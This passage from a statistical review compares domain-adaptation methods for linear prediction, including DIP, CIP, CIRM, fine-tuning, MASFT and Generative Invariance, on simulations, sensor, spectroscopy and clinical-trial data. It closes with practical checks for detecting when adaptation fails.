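*An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* reports much larger gains over the source fit. In its seven-variable simulation, the outcome has three observed causes and two observed effects. One effect equals the outcome plus noise, and the other equals twice the outcome plus noise. All noise terms have variance 1. The target domain differs from the source in either the distribution of a variable further upstream or the equation for the outcome.

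| Change in the target | Method | Variance explained (R²) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream distribution | Source fit | 0.9981 | 0.99 |
| Upstream distribution | New method | 0.9997 | 0.41 |
| Equation for the outcome | Source fit | 0.9473 | 6.33 |
| Equation for the outcome | New method | 0.9985 | 1.06 |

An older expectation-maximization method did far worse than a constant prediction, with R² values of −2.98 and −5.83. The paper attributes this to numerical instability.

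The source fit in this comparison appears to be weaker than least squares on all the covariates. A regression on the causes alone would have a root mean squared error of 1, close to the 0.99 in the table. Including the two effects as covariates lowers the minimum error variance to 1/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1/6, or a root mean squared error of 0.41. An upstream change does not alter this regression, because it does not affect the non-causal part of the fit. Ordinary least squares on all the source covariates would therefore have matched the new method without any adaptation.

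A similar calculation applies when the equation for the outcome changes. If the noise variance stays at 1, a root mean squared error of 6.33 from the causes alone means that the causal part of the prediction has a mean squared error of 6.33² − 1 = 39.1. Least squares on all covariates gives that part a weight of only 1/6, so its mean squared error would be 39.1/36 + 1/6 = 1.25. This is a root mean squared error of 1.12, compared with 1.06 for the new method. Most of the apparent gain seems to come from using the effects of the outcome.

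The second test uses MAGIC-IRRI, a published genetic network with 64 variables. After large changes to the distributions of three covariates, the source fit had an R² of −0.096, slightly worse than predicting the target mean, while the new method reached 0.568. In theory, such changes make the full source regression suboptimal, and adaptation necessary, only if the outcome directly causes at least one of the three covariates.

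On real protein measurements, the new method improved predictions for four proteins, left four unchanged and made two worse. The source data came from 853 immune cells under one stimulus and the target data from 913 cells under another, with each of the ten proteins used in turn as the outcome. R² rose from 0.297 to 0.918 for the protein Erk but fell from 0.592 to −0.146 for Mek. The paper suggests that hidden confounding, feedback and non-Gaussian noise may explain the failures.

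### Simulated shifts with target labels

Ha and Chen designed one simulation for each of their three intervention models. Each simulation has 100 covariates, thousands of source records and 200 target labels, 100 for fitting and 100 for tuning and selection. The table gives average excess target risks for the smallest intervention they tried in each simulation. The matching fine-tuned method is the one whose theory assumes that simulation's intervention model.

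| Change in the target | Source fit | DIP | CIP | Matching fine-tuned method | MASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five shocks that reach X and Y | 53.6 | 24.9 | 147 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Five covariates change their effects on others | 1.82 | 21.5 | 2.68 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Effects of Y change in four directions | 17.3 | 22.7 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Without labelled target data for fitting, DIP beat the source fit only for additive shocks, and CIP only when the effects of Y changed. When the covariates' effects on one another changed, the source fit beat both. With labelled target data, the method matched to the type of shift reduced excess risk relative to the source fit by a factor of 24 to 191. MASFT, which chooses among the fine-tuned methods, did nearly as well or slightly better without requiring the type of shift to be specified.

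A regression on the 100 fitting labels alone had an excess risk above 1,000 in all three cases. This is a poor baseline because the sample covariance matrix is nearly singular when there are as many coefficients as labels. An analyst could instead fit the regression to all 200 labels, which would give estimated excess risks of about 3.3, 0.25 and 2.2. These estimates are scaled from Ha and Chen's regressions on 2,000 or 2,500 target labels, assuming Gaussian covariates. Fine-tuning still has a clearly lower excess risk, but by a factor of 3 to 17 instead of thousands.

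### Light sensors and spectrometers

The light tunnel is a harder test because real interventions only approximate the three models. Ha and Chen predicted the red light's setting from ten other variables, using 40 target labels for fitting and 40 for validation.

| Intervention | Source fit | Pooled sources | DIP | CIP | Matching fine-tuned method | 40 target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
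| Weak disturbance of one sensor | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Changed link between two sensors | 0.115 | 43.860 | 0.076 | 29.217 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Strong disturbance of one sensor | 0.281 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.066 |

The matching fine-tuned method had the lowest error each time, but a regression on 40 target labels had only slightly higher error. DIP did worse than the source fit for the weak disturbance, which was chosen to resemble DIP's additive model, and better for the changed link, where the source fit is in theory the better starting point. So even on a device whose causal graph is known, theory was not a reliable guide, before labels were available, to whether matching would help. Pooling could also be disastrous, as in the second row, where adding sources to the source fit raised its error from 0.115 to 43.860.

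The spectroscopy experiments include the corn data described at the beginning and four tasks of predicting dry matter in mangoes. The mango domains differ in cultivar or ripeness.

| Target | Source fit | Pooled sources | DIP | MASFT | Fitting labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, spectrometer mp6 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Corn, spectrometer mp5 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
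| Mango, cultivar Caly | 1.208 | 0.944 | 1.689 | 0.642 | 0.652 |
| Mango, cultivar KP | 2.011 | 1.499 | 2.238 | 1.398 | 1.551 |
| Mango, ripe fruit | 1.821 | – | 1.929 | 1.505 | 2.062 |
| Mango, hard green fruit | 1.908 | – | 1.649 | 1.091 | 1.188 |

DIP roughly halved the source fit's error on corn, where the instrument changed but the samples did not. Pooling in the records from the third spectrometer did better than DIP and required no target data. On mangoes, DIP had a higher error than the source fit in three of four tasks. A different cultivar or stage of ripeness may change how dry matter affects the spectrum, which an additive shift cannot represent. DIP did worse on these tasks even though the experimental protocol uses labelled validation data to tune settings such as the number of directions it removes. An analyst with no labels would have to guess these settings.

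MASFT beat the source fit in all six tasks, by 17% to 75%. Its advantage over using target data alone is less certain. In the mango tasks, MASFT had 60 labels for fitting and another 120 for validation, while the target-only regression used only the first 60. For the Caly cultivar, the error was 0.642 for MASFT and 0.652 for the target-only regression, so a regression fitted to all 180 labels might well have done better than MASFT.

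### Blood-pressure patients at unusual hospitals

In 2024, García Meixide and Ríos Insua tested Generative Invariance, their method for estimating ω and K from several sources, on data from SPRINT, a US trial of blood-pressure targets. They predicted each patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk score from age, systolic blood pressure and body mass index. They trained on 19 large sites and tested on the ten of the trial's 102 sites whose patients differed most from those elsewhere.

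| Method | Median of the ten sites' mean squared errors |
|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 36.05 |
| DRIG, best of four settings | 34.49 |
| Generative Invariance | 32.43 |

Generative Invariance's median error was 10% lower than that of least squares and 6% lower than DRIG's. The test sites were chosen because they were unusual, so the shifts were large and the gain at a typical site could be smaller. The risk score uses the same formula at every site, which suits a method that assumes a stable equation for Y. But the formula also uses characteristics such as smoking and sex, which the regression omits. If these vary between sites, K may vary too.

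The comparison also favoured Generative Invariance in two ways. First, the method's predictions were averaged over 50 combinations of four training sites, which can itself reduce error. Second, the DRIG settings were γ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all below the value of 1 that corresponds to pooled least squares, so the experiment did not test DRIG's protection against shifts stronger than those in the pooled sources.

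### Matching and conditional invariance under the wrong assumptions

Chen and Bühlmann's 2020 simulations are useful because they violate the assumptions one at a time. Each comparison below uses 100 randomly generated models, with 5,000 records per environment. CIRM here is an average over sources, weighted toward those with lower source risk.

| Model | Comparison | Wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal, covariates shifted | DIP against source fit | 97 |
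| Causal, covariates shifted | DIP against source fit | 0 |
| Anticausal, Y also shifted, some covariates never disturbed | CIRM against pooled fit | about 95 |
| Anticausal, Y also shifted, every covariate disturbed | CIRM against pooled fit | 64 |
| Mixed, Y also shifted | CIRM against pooled fit | 64 |
| Mixed, Y also shifted, causes known | Residual version of CIRM against pooled fit | 96 |

DIP almost always beat the source fit in the first row, but always lost when the causal direction was reversed. The source fit in the first row had an uncorrected intercept, and recentring it would have given the target optimum. The last two rows show how much CIRM depends on knowing which covariates are causes.

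Chen and Bühlmann then altered images of handwritten digits and applied the methods to features from a neural network. When the source and target images had different patches covered, DIP classified the target digits more accurately than the source fit. When they also removed 80% of the images of six digits from the target, DIP did worse than the pooled fit and CIRM did better than both. The linear theory predicts this for a shifted outcome, although neither the images nor the classifier satisfies its assumptions exactly.

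On real data with an unknown shift, the advantage mostly disappeared. The task was to predict Amazon review ratings from 482 features of the text. Each domain was a product category with 10,000 reviews, and 14 categories served as sources and one as the target. DIP, CIP and CIRM did no better than the pooled fit on all but one of the targets shown. Using 20, 40 or 60 target labels to choose among the four methods was never worse than the pooled fit and sometimes better.

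### Why regressions on all covariates often win

Larger tabular benchmarks show a similar pattern. Zuo and Wang, as well as Kostin and colleagues, cite *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) as evidence that predictors restricted to causal or invariant covariates often do no better than ordinary models trained on all covariates. This happens even when the test domains differ substantially from the training domains.

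Kostin and colleagues give two reasons. The available sources often do not identify the invariant set, as in the gene data, where the tests accepted no set. Even a correctly identified set may predict poorly in a particular target. With unchanged means, for example, the source fit predicts better than even the true causal coefficients until the variance of its non-causal part doubles.

Zuo and Wang add that some causes of Y are usually unobserved. The observed causes may then not be invariant, and a non-causal covariate can partly stand in for the missing ones. In their example, the mean of the unobserved cause rises by 2. Regressing on the observed cause alone then gives a risk of 2 + 2² = 6. Adding the non-causal covariate, which is supposedly unstable, halves the bias and lowers the risk to 1.5 + 1² = 2.5.

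Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the non-causal correlations intact. The light tunnel results support this view, since the pooled regression on all covariates failed badly when the experimenters changed a relation between sensors. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence about domains such as US states, but weaker evidence about a replaced sensor or a new treatment policy.

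### Checking for failure

An analyst can begin by comparing the means and covariance matrices of the covariates in source and target. These also show how much the choice between the source fit and an adapted slope β_a matters:

(β_a − β_s)ᵀ Σ_t (β_a − β_s)

If the two average predictions also differ, the square of that difference is added. By the excess-risk formula, adapting lowers the target risk by this total if the adapted predictor is the target optimum, and raises it by the same amount if the source fit is optimal. For the two gauges and the (3, 1) shock of variance 2, the total is 3.21, which matches the plug-in's advantage in the gauge model (3.889 − 0.677) and its disadvantage in the causal twin (3.545 − 0.333). For a shock of variance 0.1, it is 0.056, so the choice of predictor hardly matters.

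Another check requires only a rough idea of the variance of Y, because the predictions of an optimal linear predictor cannot have a higher variance than Y. After the shock of variance 2, the variance of the source fit's predictions rises from 0.67 to 4.22. If Y still has variance 1, the source fit cannot be optimal.

An analyst with labelled sources can test the assumption behind an adapted slope. The target-covariance plug-in requires the covariance between X and Y to be the same in every source. Methods that estimate ω and K require the covariance between X and the residual Y − ω̂ᵀX to be the same across sources, within sampling error. The second check only works if at least one source is left out when estimating ω, because causal Dantzig fitted to two sources makes their residual covariances equal by construction.

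In the earlier example with a shock to the hidden cause, two sources gave the wrong estimate ω̂ = 2 but had the same residual covariance, −1. In a third source, where an ordinary shock raises the variance of X to 10, the residual covariance is 11 − 2·10 = −9, and this difference reveals the error. A source with another shock to the hidden cause might not reveal it, so passing the test provides only limited reassurance.

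To test the entire procedure, the analyst can hold out a whole source, treat it as the target with its outcomes hidden, repeat every step including tuning, and compare the result with the source fit. Splitting records at random within sources would not test adaptation to a new domain, because the training and test records would come from the same mixture of domains. The held-out source should differ from the others in roughly the way the target does. Checking the errors for each source also helps, since an average over 51 states can obscure an outlier like Alaska.

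Target labels are the most direct check, and a few can reveal a large failure. In Chen and Bühlmann's three-covariate example, the source fit's predictions are off by 1.6 on average and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, so even one label would make the problem obvious. Choosing between slopes takes more labels. For the gauges after the shock of variance 2, with Gaussian variables, the difference in average squared error between the plug-in and the source fit reaches two standard errors with about a dozen labels.

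The comparison should test every candidate on the same labelled cases and include the source fit, its recentred version and a regression on target data alone. The target-only regression needs separate labels for fitting. The winner's error on the labels used to select it tends to be too low, so an analyst who has to report the expected error should keep some labels aside to estimate it.
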